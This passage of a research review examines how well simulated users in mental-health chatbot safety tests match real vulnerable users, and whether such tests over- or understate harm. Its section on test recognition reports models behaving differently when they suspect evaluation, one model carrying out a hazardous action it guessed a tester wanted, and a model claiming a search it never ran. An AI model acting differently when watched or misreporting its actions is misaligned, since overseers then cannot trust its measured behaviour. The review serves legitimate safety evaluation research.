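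- **Emotion.** The same model named the main emotion in each message, or marked it as neutral.
- **Variety of vocabulary.** Depressed people often repeat themselves. The score is the average number of words a patient gets through before repetition brings the share of different words down to 72%.
- **Length.** This covers words per message and words per sentence.
- **Markers of depression.** These are absolute words such as "always" and "nothing", words linked to low mood, and hesitations such as "um".

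| Measure | Real patients | Simulated patients (range of 14 set-ups) |
|---|---|---|
| Words per message | 18 | 64 to 319 |
| Words per sentence | 9 | 15 to 28 |
| Vocabulary score, average | 66 | 58 to 118 |
| Vocabulary score, standard deviation between patients | 24 | 7 to 10 |
| Messages with a marker of depression | 34% | 50% to 93% |
| Markers per 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) | 23.6 | 5.6 to 22.3 |

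Even the tersest simulated patients wrote three and a half times as much per message as real ones. Much of the extra text is self-analysis. One simulated patient, a programmer with unexplained exhaustion, tells the therapist that perhaps a second passes between noticing a self-critical thought and the rush of feeling that follows. The simulated patients also resembled one another far more than real patients did. A higher share of their messages contained a marker of depression, but this is weaker evidence of a difference because longer messages are more likely to include a word like "always".

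The simulated patients also changed faster than the real ones. Throughout the first 16 turns, more than 40% of the real patients were still in the problem stage. The simulated patients began to leave it around turn 3, and by about turn 5 trust, joy and anticipation were replacing their fear and sadness. The real patients' emotions were flatter and more mixed, and at any given turn a quarter to a half of these patients expressed no clear emotion.

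In SIM-VAIL, chatbots' concerning behaviour grew as conversations went on. If the same happens in other safety tests, it could matter a great deal that simulated users recover early. A simulated user who feels hopeful by the fifth turn, however badly the target model has behaved, ends the riskiest part of the conversation too soon. Making the test longer would then mostly add turns that are easy for the model to handle.

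Hoang and colleagues combined the five measures into a score out of 100, much as the User-Sim Index does for customers. The 14 set-ups scored between 34.0 and 62.5. Larger models were not reliably better. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the smallest, came first under PATIENT-Ψ, while gpt-oss-120b came last under Roleplay-doh and scored below the smaller gpt-oss-20b under both frameworks. Hoang and colleagues suspect that stronger models sound too coherent and self-aware. PATIENT-Ψ beat Roleplay-doh for six of the seven models. This is somewhat encouraging for persona writers, because a better description of the patient helped more than a bigger model. But the highest-scoring set-up still averaged 142 words per message.

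Twenty mental health professionals checked the ranking by reading pairs of simulated conversations next to a real one and choosing the more realistic. Their majority choice agreed with the ranking in 92% of pairs, although individual experts agreed with one another only moderately. The two conversations in each pair were at least four places apart in the ranking, so the check did not cover closer pairs. The experts also saw only the first three patient messages, which is enough to judge style but not speed of recovery. The evidence on recovery therefore depends on the stage labels. The model that assigned them matched the experts' majority for 80% of messages.

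A bigger weakness of the comparison is that the real patients spoke to a human, while the simulated ones spoke to a language model acting as the therapist. In the published examples, the model asks two or three questions at once, including what a small step forward might look like. Such questions invite long, hopeful answers, so the therapist may account for part of the difference. About a third of the real conversations were also transcripts of counselling, where a hesitation such as "um" is natural. Hardly anyone types "um" to a chatbot, so a simulator that copied these patients perfectly could still be wrong for a chatbot test.

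Data from Ash, a mental health chatbot made by the company Slingshot AI, remove some of this doubt, because both the real and the simulated users talked to chatbots. Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2025), in *DIAL*, counted "change talk", in which a user sets a goal or commits to a healthy action. It appeared in about 15% of real users' messages and about 40% of messages from users played by ordinary language models. Real users turned aggressive towards the chatbot in about 0.5% of messages, while users played by GPT-4o almost never did. Outside mental health, *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) also describes simulated users as wordier and more easily satisfied than real ones. Simulated users evidently improve too quickly with chatbots as well, though the figure of 18 words per message may not carry over.

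### A reliable judge and an uncertain user

For suicide risk, the best evidence on how well models portray users comes from *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (June 2026), the human validation of VERA-MH. Clinicians wrote ten personas, each with a level of suicide risk (none, low, high or immediate) and a disclosure style (low, moderate or high). Three language models each played all ten personas with each of three target models, producing 90 conversations.

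The automated judge agreed well with the clinicians' consensus, scoring 0.81. The choice of model made little difference, as four different judges scored between 0.77 and 0.82. The judges were weaker at detecting serious failures, missing between 15% and 23% of the cases where the clinicians' consensus was that a chatbot's behaviour had high potential for harm.

The clinicians also rated the simulated users, without being told what the personas prescribed. One of the six had helped write the personas, so Bentley and colleagues left that person's ratings out. The remaining ratings matched the prescribed level of risk in 149 of 208 cases (71.6%), but the prescribed disclosure style in only 65 of 178 (36.5%).

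Random guessing among the three disclosure styles would be right a third of the time. Clinicians could therefore barely tell whether a simulated person had been instructed to hint or to speak plainly. Most of the wrong ratings were off by one level, as most wrong random guesses on a three-level scale would be. Clinicians rated the disclosure as more open than prescribed 58 times and less open 55 times.

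This is a serious problem for a test meant to cover people who hint, like the teenager with the violent stepfather. If simulated users don't keep to their disclosure style, a tester can't learn how a chatbot handles hints by comparing personas told to hint with personas told to speak plainly.

The simulated user may not be the only cause. A chatbot that asks directly about suicide can get a plain answer from someone who meant to stay vague, as a good counsellor might. Clinicians may also disagree about what counts as open. Real people sometimes disclose in ways that a three-level scale doesn't capture. Stamatis and colleagues describe an Ash user who had made up a code of shapes and colours for thoughts of self-harm and how close they were to acting on them. When the user later wrote only in code, the app's separate safety classifier missed it, though the chatbot interpreted it correctly.

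In 53 of the 59 mismatches on risk, clinicians saw less risk than the persona prescribed. Language models may tone down despair, which would make the portrayal poor and the test too easy. Alternatively, the simulated users may have concealed their risk successfully. That would be a good portrayal, since a person at high risk who discloses little should look safer than they are, and a chatbot is likely to miss such a person. Separate results for the personas with low disclosure would help to distinguish these explanations.

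The simulated users' median realism rating was 4 out of 5 for how they presented as people with mental health problems, but 3 out of 5 for how they communicated. The average communication rating ranged from 2.5 with Claude Opus 4.1 to 3.2 with Gemini 3. Clinicians said the users repeated themselves, which is only noticeable over a whole conversation. This may help explain why the doctors in SIM-VAIL, who saw only single messages, gave higher ratings.

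A judge's reliability doesn't show that the simulated users are realistic. In the VERA-MH study, the judge agreed with clinicians about equally well whether or not the clinicians found the user realistic. Scoring a chatbot's replies to an implausible person is no harder than scoring its replies to a plausible one. High agreement means that the test accurately measures the rate of harm in simulated conversations, but it doesn't show how close that rate is to the real one.

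The version of VERA-MH that Belli and colleagues described in May 2026 has 100 personas instead of ten. In early versions, simulated users wrote several grammatical paragraphs, described their state of mind between asterisks and thanked the chatbot profusely. The instructions now ask for language that suits the persona and let users leave when they expect no more useful help. Many do leave, apparently out of frustration. The developers also gave the users a memory of what they had already said, which seems to reduce repetition. To limit stereotyping, they left race out of the personas and hid the personas' names from the model playing them.

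These changes address the faults clinicians complained about, but the ratings from the validation study apply only to the earlier simulated users. Belli and colleagues write that realism needs its own study, as careful as the one on the judge. They are unsure what standard that study should use. Clinicians know how people talk in therapy, but people are usually much more direct with a chatbot, so a clinician might mark down a simulated user for being as blunt as real chatbot users are.

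### Psychologists as stand-ins for patients

*MINDEVAL*, the benchmark from Sword Health, instead compares simulated patients with psychologists playing patients. Ten psychologists typed to an AI clinician for 25 minutes at a time, working from the same kind of profile that the simulated patients receive. The researchers sampled 432 of the resulting turns and had GPT-5 Chat write the patient's side with four different prompts. They then plotted every message on a two-dimensional map that places similar texts close together, and measured the average distance between the model's messages and the psychologists'.

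| Prompt for the simulated patient | Distance from the psychologists' messages |
|---|---|
| Full profile and writing instructions | 40.5 |
| Profile without writing instructions | 41.6 |
| Writing instructions without profile | 48.5 |
| One-sentence description of the role | 63.6 |

The full prompt produced messages closest to the psychologists', and the ranking supports the claim that detailed personas make simulated patients more lifelike. The distances are hard to interpret without knowing how far apart two psychologists' messages are. The measure also seems to miss some obvious faults. Without writing instructions, the model's messages were almost ten times as long as the psychologists', yet removing those instructions from the full prompt added only about one point to the distance.

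The psychologists' advantage over the patients in PSI-Bench is that they typed to a chatbot, but they were not ill. A close match to them would show that a language model can imitate a professional's idea of a patient. If psychologists overplay some symptoms or explain themselves too well, the simulated patient can copy these errors and still score highly.

The psychologists found that simulated patients shared information too readily and accepted suggestions at once. On the map, most messages in the area of brief replies, where patients did not immediately agree or engage, came from humans. Detailed profiles also produced caricatures, such as a 60-year-old lawyer, traumatised by an old case, who sounded ominous whatever the topic. Adding more restrictions on style made different patients sound alike. The researchers call this a trade-off between keeping to the profile and talking naturally,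 which suggests that more detail may not make a persona realistic.

The final *MINDEVAL* benchmark also excludes imminent self-harm and threats to other people, the situations where fidelity matters most. The researchers first tried to include crises, but the models either answered safely every time or refused to continue, sometimes because the provider's filters blocked them. The benchmark's realism check therefore covers only distressed patients in fairly safe conversations.

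### Training a simulator on real users

Training an ordinary assistant on real conversations might make it talk like someone in distress, even if instructions cannot. Zhu and colleagues tried this with conversations from users of Ash. Their method borrows an idea from image generation, in which one model produces fakes, another tries to spot them, and the first learns from what the second detects.

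1. The researchers train a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, to predict what real users wrote in up to 160,000 sessions. The model sees the user's profile, summaries of earlier sessions, recent messages and a summary of the session it is about to re-enact.
2. This simulator holds new conversations with chatbots. A smaller model, the detector, learns to tell them from real ones. After every user message, it estimates the probability p that the session is real.
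3. Each simulated message gets a reward, the change it causes in the detector's log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)). A message that lowers p from 50% to 20% earns about −1.4.
4. At the messages with the highest and lowest rewards, the simulator writes eight alternatives. The researchers pair the best with the worst, and keep the pair only if the best made the session look more real and the worst made it look less so.
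5. Further training makes the simulator more likely to write the better message of each pair and less likely to write the worse one. The researchers then train a fresh detector on the improved simulator's conversations and repeat the cycle, three times in all.

Using fixed pairs is meant to keep the simulator from learning tricks that fool the detector without sounding human, which could happen if it were optimized continuously against the detector's score.

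Zhu and colleagues report that the detector's accuracy fell from almost perfect to almost random. That description fits short exchanges best. Two detectors in their results were right about 53% of the time after the first turn but 87% and 90% of the time by turn 25, apparently because small oddities add up over a long conversation.

Predictive validity matters more to a safety tester than whether simulated users can fool a detector. It is how well results with simulated users predict results with real users of the same system. Zhu and colleagues measured it by using GPT-5 to check the chatbot's messages for more than 35 kinds of fault, including invalidating replies, confusing wording, invented facts and failure to follow the crisis protocol. For 14 versions of the chatbot, they compared the fault rates in conversations with real users and with simulated ones. A correlation of 1 would mean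 that the simulated rates rose and fell exactly with the real ones.

| Simulated user | Correlation with real fault rates |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted | 0.48 |
| Kimi K2, prompted | 0.56 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, prompted | 0.63 |
| Trained on real sessions only | 0.53 |
| After one round against the detector | 0.69 |
| After two rounds | 0.82 |
| After three rounds | 0.78 |

Training simulators on real sessions brought the overall fault rate close to the rate with real users. Real users met a fault in 3.02% of the chatbot's messages, and trained simulators in 3.07% to 3.31%. Models that were only prompted to act as users met faults in 0.98% to 2.54% of messages, so they missed between a sixth and two thirds of the faults. But the simulator trained only on real sessions was no better than a prompted Llama at predicting which chatbots had more faults. Its predictions improved with the rounds of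 training against the detector, so a tester who checked only the average rate would have thought the simulator was finished before those rounds.

The correlation of 0.82 is the best evidence so far that simulators can be repaired, though it comes from 14 chatbots. A standard calculation gives a plausible range of roughly 0.51 to 0.94. Most of that overlaps with the range for prompted Llama, which is 0.15 to 0.87. Each simulator comes from a single training run, and 0.82 is the highest of several results on the same 14 chatbots.

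Zhu and colleagues also repeated a trial in which Slingshot AI had retrained three chatbots to reduce faults.

| Chatbot | Fault rate with simulated users | Fault rate with real users |
|---|---|---|
| Based on Qwen | 2.65%, then 3.25% after retraining | 2.71%, then 3.56% |
| Based on Llama | 2.42%, then 2.87% | 2.32%, then 2.64% |
| Based on GPT | 1.78%, then 2.13% | 1.54%, then 1.42% |

The paper describes the trends as consistent for all three chatbots. The table supports this for two, and only the Qwen chatbot's rise was statistically significant with real users. For the GPT chatbot, the simulation predicted a significant rise, but the real rate fell slightly, by an amount that chance could explain. The simulation results would still have given the company a good reason not to release the retrained models.

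The results are much less informative about people in crisis, because the correlation covers more than 35 faults together, and failure to follow the crisis protocol is only one of them. A simulator could predict very well how often the chatbot asks repetitive questions or uses clumsy wording, but badly misjudge how often it misses a hint of suicidal thoughts.

The simulator can also imitate only the people in its data, who were English-speaking users of a mental health app and had agreed to share their conversations. They are unlikely to include someone whose paranoia extends to the app or whose dementia makes it too confusing to use. Training can also lose rare users. Zhu and colleagues found that as the data grew, the simulator learned common patterns at the expense of unusual ones, and the rounds against the detector restored only part of the variety. Each detector learned from about 800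 real sessions. A group that accounts for one session in a thousand may not appear in them at all, in which case the detector won't flag its absence from the simulated sessions.

Training also gives up some control, because a trained simulator re-enacts the kinds of session in its data, while a persona writer can describe a person for whom no data exist. *MINDEVAL* found prompting much more effective for its purpose than training on human data, probably because playing a patient with a detailed history requires a model that follows complicated instructions. Other fixes keep the persona and add psychological structure to it. *SimAI* (2026) took this approach and had 30 mental health professionals and trainees interview and rate its simulated patients. Such ratings can detect an unconvincing patient, but they are again impressions of realism, with no failure rate from real people to compare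 against.

### The missing comparison

No study has yet compared failure rates for real and simulated members of one vulnerable group using the same chatbot. Stamatis and colleagues, whose team overlaps with Zhu's, come closest. They tested Ash on published sets of questions about suicide and self-harm, and its failure rate ranged from 0.4% to 11.3% depending on the set. They then examined 20,000 real conversations and found three in which someone had mentioned self-harm and received no crisis resources. These three were 0.38% of the 800 conversations an automated judge had flagged. They found no such failure for suicide risk.

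The two sides of the comparison differ in too many ways to show that the artificial tests overstated the danger many times over. The test questions were fixed prompts, not simulated users with a history. The tests used the conversational model alone, while the safety classifier also protected real users. Failure in the real conversations meant providing no crisis resources, but the 11.3% is the share of test questions that Ash answered directly, including low-risk questions to which a direct answer may be appropriate. Clinicians also read only conversations that the judge had flagged and the classifier had missed, so any hint of risk that the judge missed would not be counted as a failure. Stamatis and colleagues therefore call their real-world figure a lower bound.

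A decisive study would take one group, such as adults who express suicidal thoughts, and one version of a chatbot with all its filters. Researchers would collect real conversations between the group and the chatbot, then have the same chatbot talk with simulated users built from a separate sample of the group. Clinicians who didn't know which conversations were real would judge both sets by the same definition of failure. Repeating the study with several versions of the chatbot would show whether tests with simulated users at least rank the versions correctly, which is often all a developer needs.

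If the chatbot failed 2% of real users in the group and 1% of simulated ones, the researchers would need about 2,300 conversations of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The judge flagged about 4% of Ash conversations, so a company would have to search nearly 60,000 to find 2,300 real ones, and more if many of the flags were false. A search of that size is manageable, since Zhu and colleagues trained on 160,000 conversations.

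Finding the right conversations is the harder part. A search that relies on explicit statements would mostly find real people who speak plainly, and simulated users would resemble those people more closely than they resemble the whole group. Clinicians would also have to read a random sample of unflagged conversations to find out how many people only hint at a crisis and how the chatbot responded to them.

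## Do tests with simulated vulnerable users understate or overstate harm?

For many decisions, whether a test understates or overstates harm matters more than by how much. If simulated users elicit less harm from a chatbot than real users do, a bad score is a serious warning, but a good score proves little. If they elicit more, a good score is reassuring, but a bad one may be a false alarm. The remedy also depends on the direction of the error, because making the personas harder to help would correct an understatement but worsen an overstatement.

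Researchers who distrust the default behavior of simulated users expect tests to understate harm, because the language model playing the user speaks plainly and accepts help. The opposite worry is that tests overstate harm, because testers deliberately seek out failures and their conversations go wrong far more often than ordinary ones.

### Hints and plain statements

Simulated users tend to reveal their persona's details early, and in VERA-MH clinicians could barely tell personas told to hint from those told to speak openly. This biases a test only if the models being tested handle hints worse than plain statements. Two studies from 2025 examined whether they do, using models that developers have since replaced.

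*The Psychogenic Machine*, from September 2025, directly compared simulated users who state their delusions with ones who hide them. Its test, psychosis-bench, has 16 scenarios in eight pairs, all written by a clinician. Both versions of a pair open with the same three messages. The user then states the delusion and the harmful plan outright in the explicit version, but hides both behind requests that could be innocent in the implicit one. In one implicit scenario, a user who is in effect founding a cult asks about running a commune, then requests a sample agreement for pooling members' assets. The paper tested eight models on all 16 scenarios and used GPT-4o mini to judge their replies.

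| Average score | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| Confirming the delusion (0 to 2) | 0.76 | 1.07 |
| Enabling harm (0 to 2) | 0.56 | 0.82 |
| Replies that pointed to help (out of 6) | 2.89 | 1.55 |

If half of real users hinted and half spoke plainly, the models would point users to help 2.22 times per conversation on average. A test whose simulated users all spoke plainly would give an average of 2.89, which is 30% too high.

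The two versions differ in what the user asks for as well as how openly they speak, so disclosure style may not explain the whole gap. Unlike the target model, the judge also saw a label for the type of harm in each scenario. It could therefore mark down a helpful answer about communes that would be harmless for nearly everyone who asked.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Identify Implicit Suicidal Ideation?*, tested eight models on messages that only hinted at suicidal thoughts. A language model wrote the 1,308 messages, which combined thought patterns linked to suicide risk with troubles such as unemployment or grief. Each model answered every message twice, once with neutral instructions and once with a warning that the person had been expressing existential concerns. With neutral instructions, the share of replies that GPT-4 rated harmful ranged from 1.2%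 to 20.3% across the models. The warning lowered this share for seven of the eight models, and GPT-4o mini's fell from 7.8% to 2.0%. But the share rated suitable also fell for six models, and DeepSeek-R1's dropped from 60.8% to 34.3%. Warning a model may therefore reduce harmful replies without improving the support it gives.

The study included no explicit messages for comparison, so it can't show how much hinting matters. Its hints may also be easier to recognize than real ones. They averaged 254 tokens, much longer than the frightened teenager's question about buses. The researchers kept only messages that two annotators agreed contained suicidal ideation, so the models were never tested on hints too faint for the annotators to notice.

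Newer models produce much less harmful content. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm, with user messages written by clinicians and crisis counsellors. The median model met 94.5% of the criteria for avoiding harmful content and 82.5% of those for recognising the crisis. Models still have more trouble with hints than with plain statements. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) describes 300 role-plays that 50 clinicians designed for the company Mpathic. Models generally handled explicit suicide risk better than less clear cases. They did worse still on eating disorders, where users may present symptoms as discipline or fitness. Transluce's assessment found a similar weakness when users asked for fiction or farewell notes.

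### Short conversations and missing help

The simulated patients in PSI-Bench became hopeful by about the fifth turn, and SIM-VAIL ends a conversation as soon as the simulated user judges that the chatbot being tested has failed. Either can hide harm that comes later. If a chatbot has a 1% chance of failing in each of the first five turns and a 5% chance in each turn after that, about 5% of five-turn conversations and 56% of 20-turn conversations contain a failure. Stopping at the first failure leaves out whatever the chatbot would have done next, though it does not change the number of failed conversations.

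Models in DistressBench scored 74.2% on single messages and 68.5% on conversations, nearly all of which had three user messages. Rein and colleagues also published 20 conversations with one Gemini model, each about 40 exchanges long, and 18 contained at least one violation. The contributors who wrote the users' side were trying to cause violations, so length alone does not explain that result.

Some harm comes from a model failing to direct a user to help, and a rubric that counts only harmful content would miss it. In DistressBench conversations where models met every criterion for recognising the crisis, they still missed at least one step towards help that the clinicians had specified 35.3% of the time. In most of these cases the model offered some other route to a person who could help, but in 5.5% of them it never offered one.

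A chatbot can also withdraw from the conversation. In *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (Judd, Vaz and colleagues, 2025), 43 clinicians and trainees played fictional clients who revealed seven risk factors for suicide, one per message and in random order. They put each disclosure into their own words and rated 829 replies from OLMo-2-32b, an open model. As the risk factors accumulated, the model became less likely to invite the client to keep talking, though good clinical practice is to keep the conversation open. Because every message added a risk factor, the study can't separate the effect of growing risk from that of a longer conversation. A person who feels dismissed may stop asking for help, and a count of dangerous replies would not include that harm.

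### Whether the target model recognises the test

A target model might behave better when it detects signs of a test. This would bias a result only if the model can distinguish simulated users from real ones and responds differently when it detects those signs.

Models recognise many ordinary tests easily. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.2 sorted transcripts into tests and real use. It labelled at least 98.9% of the transcripts from every category of traditional test as tests, but only 5.4% of real ChatGPT conversations. Those tests covered mathematics, programming and misconduct such as cheating, and they often had a recognisable format, such as exam-style questions, which a simulated conversation about loneliness lacks. GPT-5.2 was also asked directly whether each transcript was a test. When it wasn't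 asked, it reasoned about being tested in 1.2% to 26.8% of the misconduct tests, depending on the group, and in 0.018% of real conversations.

Simulated users also differ from real ones in other detectable ways. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) reports that a simple classifier told real from simulated behaviour with 94.7% to 99.6% accuracy on coding and writing tasks. This held for all 20 simulators, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. A target model could use the same cues to recognise a test, but the result doesn't show that any model does, and SIM-VAIL's researchers saw no target model recognise their test. Training the simulator can remove at least the cues that people notice. In *TRACER* (2026), annotators who saw a real and a simulated conversation side by side picked the real one over 98% of the time when a general-purpose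 model played the user. When a model trained to simulate users played the part, they were right 49.5% of the time, which is no better than guessing.

The evidence is mixed on whether models act more safely when they recognise a test. In *SayDo* (2026), a test of models that control robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of episodes in which its reasoning mentioned a possible test and 39% of the others. An obvious hazard could prompt both the mention of a test and more caution, so recognising the test may not have caused the difference. In one episode, a model reasoned that it might be in a test and that the tester probably wanted the hazardous action, then carried it out. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises earlier work in which models that mentioned a possible test often behaved more safely, but inserting or deleting these mentions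 barely changed the answers of open-weight reasoning models. Recognising a test therefore probably lowers measured harm, but none of these studies measured the size of the effect in conversations with people in crisis.

### Tests that look for failures

Tests can overstate harm when a failure rate among scenarios is taken for a failure rate among users. Suppose a chatbot endorses a reckless plan 30% of the time when a manic user asks it to. If 5% of manic users' conversations contain such a request, this failure occurs in 1.5% of their conversations, but a test in which every simulated manic user makes the request would report 30%. Simulators instructed to seek failure, like SIM-VAIL's, increase the figure further by persisting with requests that many people would drop.

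Choosing scenarios for their difficulty can also distort comparisons between models. OpenAI's "challenging prompts" are taken from real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. Williams and colleagues compared them with ChatGPT conversations drawn at random, each cut off after a user's message so that the new model could write the next reply. After the model's release, they checked the predicted rates of misbehaviour against real use. Where a rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the random conversations correctly predicted a rise or a fall in 92% of cases, while the challenging prompts did so in 54%, which is close to chance. The comparison covers only a few kinds of prohibited content, so the percentages are rough. But it counts against the common argument that hard cases show which model is safer even if they are useless for estimating rates.

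Random sampling also leads to errors. In one kind of misbehaviour, a model used its browser as a calculator and acted as if it had done a search. This turned out to be 21 times as common as predicted. People in crisis would also be scarce in a random sample, and the researchers excluded ChatGPT's Temporary Chats, which people may prefer for things they want to keep secret. The researchers suggest oversampling risky conversations and reweighting the results to catch rare failures.

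A rubric can also overstate harm. When Stamatis and colleagues tested Ash, it gave direct answers 11.3% of the time, almost entirely to questions that clinicians had rated as lower risk, such as a request for advice on coping with suicidal thoughts. It answered none of the high-risk questions directly and only 0.17% of the very-high-risk ones.

### The same user with and without a delusion

Testers can learn something from simulated users without knowing their exact bias if they compare two that differ in one respect. Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues made such a comparison in *Lost in Delusion* (June 2026). They collected 40 publicly documented cases of chatbots reinforcing delusions, from news reports, court documents and people's own accounts. Claude Opus 4.6 recombined details of these cases into 30 personas. Some believe that an AI is conscious or godlike, some depend on one emotionally,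 and others believe they have a spiritual mission. A Qwen model played the users for 16 turns.

The user's distress rises through four phases: none, mild, moderate, and moderate with thoughts of self-harm, suicide or harming others. The pace varies across three trajectories. The first gives each phase four turns, the second stays at moderate distress for eight turns, and the third stays at mild distress for eight. The last phase always takes four turns. Every persona has a delusional version and a version without delusions. Both start with the same untroubled messages and go through the same levels of distress. Running these simulations with six target models and several sets of instructions for them produced 4,200 conversations.

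The matched version serves as a control. SIM-VAIL also compared ill users with a healthy one, but the healthy user brought smaller problems, so lower stakes could explain part of the difference. Here the distress is the same by design. Write h_d and h_c for the true failure rates with delusional users and their controls, and k_d and k_c for the measured ones. Then

k_d − k_c = (h_d − h_c) + [(k_d − h_d) − (k_c − h_c)]

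The part in square brackets is the difference between the two fidelity errors. If the simulator is too wordy or too frank in both versions, and this shifts both rates by the same amount, the errors cancel and the comparison is correct even though both rates are wrong. The errors don't cancel if the simulator simulates distress well but delusions badly.

| Target model | Replies that went along with the delusion | Effect of the delusion on how often the model pointed to help |
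|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 | Under 5% | More often |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 41% | More often |
| Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B, Qwen3 30B | 53% to 61% | Less often |

The effect was largest in OLMo 3 7B, which in the last phase pointed to help in 37.2% of its replies to distressed users without a delusion and 8.3% of its replies to delusional ones, a 4.5-fold difference. The weaker models still recognized the distress. When Aquilina and colleagues had the models assess it before replying, every model rated it as moderate in at least 88% of the delusional users' last four turns. This assessment made the models less likely to enable harm, but only when the user was not delusional. Having the models assess the delusion and giving them guidance on how to reply reduced their agreement with it. The pace of the decline barely changed the average results.

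Leaving out a group of users can thus bias a test's results in different directions for different models. A test without delusional users would make the three weakest models look better at offering help than they are, but would make GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 look slightly worse.

The absolute rates are less reliable than the comparison. All users reach the last phase however well the chatbot responds. This prevents the early recovery seen in PSI-Bench, but it also rules out recovery in response to good support. Aquilina and colleagues call the messages stylised compared with real chat logs. Two clinically trained raters recognised the intended level of distress well, with agreement of 0.81, where 1 is perfect, but agreement on whether a message was delusional was only 0.57. If some of the delusional users did not sound delusional, the true effect could be larger than measured.

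### The app and the API

Testing through the API instead of the app can also shift a result. *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, a Princeton-led audit published in April 2026, measured the difference for two ChatGPT models. Kimi K2 played the user, starting from 14 opening messages about conspiracies, delusions or pseudoscience. It used each opening once with each model on each interface, for a total of 56 conversations of 20 turns. For the app, research assistants copied every message across by hand. Two of them rated each reply for undesirable behaviour, such as flattery or reinforcing a delusion, and desirable behaviour, such as pushing back.

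An API test would have overstated the harm from GPT-4o and slightly understated the harm from GPT-5. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much undesirable behaviour through the API as in the app, and it referred users to outside help 40 times as often in the app. GPT-5 behaved somewhat worse in the app. An API test would also have exaggerated the improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-5. In the app, GPT-4o showed three times as much undesirable behaviour as GPT-5, but the API results imply about six times as much or more.

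These ratios are imprecise because there were only 14 conversations per combination and the raters agreed only moderately. The date of the test also mattered. In August 2025, an earlier benchmark found about ten times as much undesirable as desirable behaviour from GPT-5 through the API. In October, the auditors used the same API and found roughly the reverse. Transluce later found that current models were generally no safer in their apps than through the API, so the large gap for GPT-4o may not apply to newer products.

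The app sessions had no memory of earlier chats, and that memory may matter more for vulnerable users than the interface does. The replays in *DelusionEval* also lacked the original product's memory and instructions, so Moore and colleagues warn that they may understate delusional behaviour in real use. The missing memory and instructions may explain part of the gap between GPT-4o's rate in the replays and its rate in the original conversations. The selection of harmful conversations also widened that gap, and nobody outside OpenAI can reconstruct the product well enough to separate the two causes.

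### The direction of each error

| Feature of the test | Effect on measured harm |
|---|---|
| Users state the danger plainly | Down |
| Users recover or leave early | Down, if risk grows during the conversation |
| The rubric counts only dangerous replies | Down |
| The target model recognises the test | Probably down, by an unknown amount |
| The simulated user tries to cause a failure | Up |
| The tester picks difficult scenarios | Up, if readers take the result as a rate among users |
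| The rubric penalises acceptable answers | Up |
| The tester uses the API instead of the app | Up for GPT-4o, down for GPT-5 |
| The conversation has no long history | Unknown, since Lee's history made some models riskier and others safer |

A test whose simulated users have ordinary instructions and a realistic mix of problems most likely understates harm, because most of its remaining errors lower the measured harm. An adversarial test probably overstates how often vulnerable users meet a failure, since few of them try to cause one. But it may understate how often the chatbot fails users who only hint at their problems, because the simulated user is both persistent and easy to read. No study has measured these two errors on the same scale, so their combined effect is unknown.

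An experiment that varied only disclosure style could start to do so:

1. Clinicians write a set of situations and put each into a plain, a guarded and a vague version, with the same facts and the same request.
2. Other clinicians rate how open each message is without knowing which version it is. The researchers discard messages that miss their intended level, as most did in VERA-MH.
3. The target model answers all three versions, and clinicians score the replies.
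4. The researchers sort real users' messages by the same scale, let the same target model answer them in context, as Williams and colleagues did, and have the replies scored in the same way.

Detecting a difference between failure rates of 20% and 30% would take about 290 conversations per level from each source, or roughly 1,750 in total. If the rates matched at every level, the only error would be in the share of simulated users who speak plainly, and reweighting would correct it. If the target model failed more often with real hints than with written ones, tests would understate harm even after reweighting. Repeating the third step with simulated users told to try to cause a failure would show how much that instruction raises the failure rate.

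Developers hold most of the records of real conversations, but outside researchers could start with the public WildChat collection. When Williams and colleagues used it in place of OpenAI's own data, they correctly predicted which of two models would behave better about 64% of the time. But WildChat's conversations date from 2023 and 2024, and its users agreed to have them published, which someone hiding a crisis might well refuse to do.

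## Children, cognitively impaired people and users with limited literacy

Most of the evidence on whether simulated users behave like real ones comes from adults, either ordinary customers or people with a psychiatric condition. To simulate another group, testers need specialists who know how its members talk to chatbots, or records of those conversations. Both are harder to find for children, people with cognitive impairments and people who read with difficulty. A correct reply can also hurt people in these groups if they misunderstand it, and adding a diagnosis to a persona doesn't solve that problem.

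### Simulated children and teenagers

The first validated version of VERA-MH, the suicide-risk test, had no personas under 18. According to *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, the test's developers left minors out to limit complexity and because regulation of young people's use of AI was still changing. A chatbot's score therefore did not measure how it would respond to suicidal minors.

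Several other tests do simulate minors. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Across Child Development Stages*, Murali, Afroogh and colleagues (2025) argue that developers' safety training implicitly serves a "modal adult user", and they simulate children at different developmental stages. *LLM Safety for Children* (2025) builds its simulated children from 11 personality traits and 25 interests, then has a language model with weaker safeguards play them and try to provoke harmful replies.

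Children's questions often give no sign of the child's age. Arif, Borah and Mihalcea (2026), in *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI*, tested how much this matters for children aged 7 to 11. They wrote 500 questions based on what parents, teachers and childcare workers had reported online. One question asks whether it is okay to lie to make someone happy. A second version adds a clue to the child's age, in this case a mention of a school friend's funny-looking drawing. In a third condition, the question has no clue, but the target model's instructions say that it is talking to a child aged 7 to 11.

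A judge model scored 13 target models from 1 to 5 on how well their answers suited a child. Clues that the user was a child raised the average by 0.89 points, and stating the age raised it by another 0.78. A low score without clues isn't necessarily the target model's fault, since an adult could have asked the same question, but a child would still receive that answer. A simulated child who keeps mentioning school will probably get more careful answers than a real child who simply asks, so the test will understate harm.

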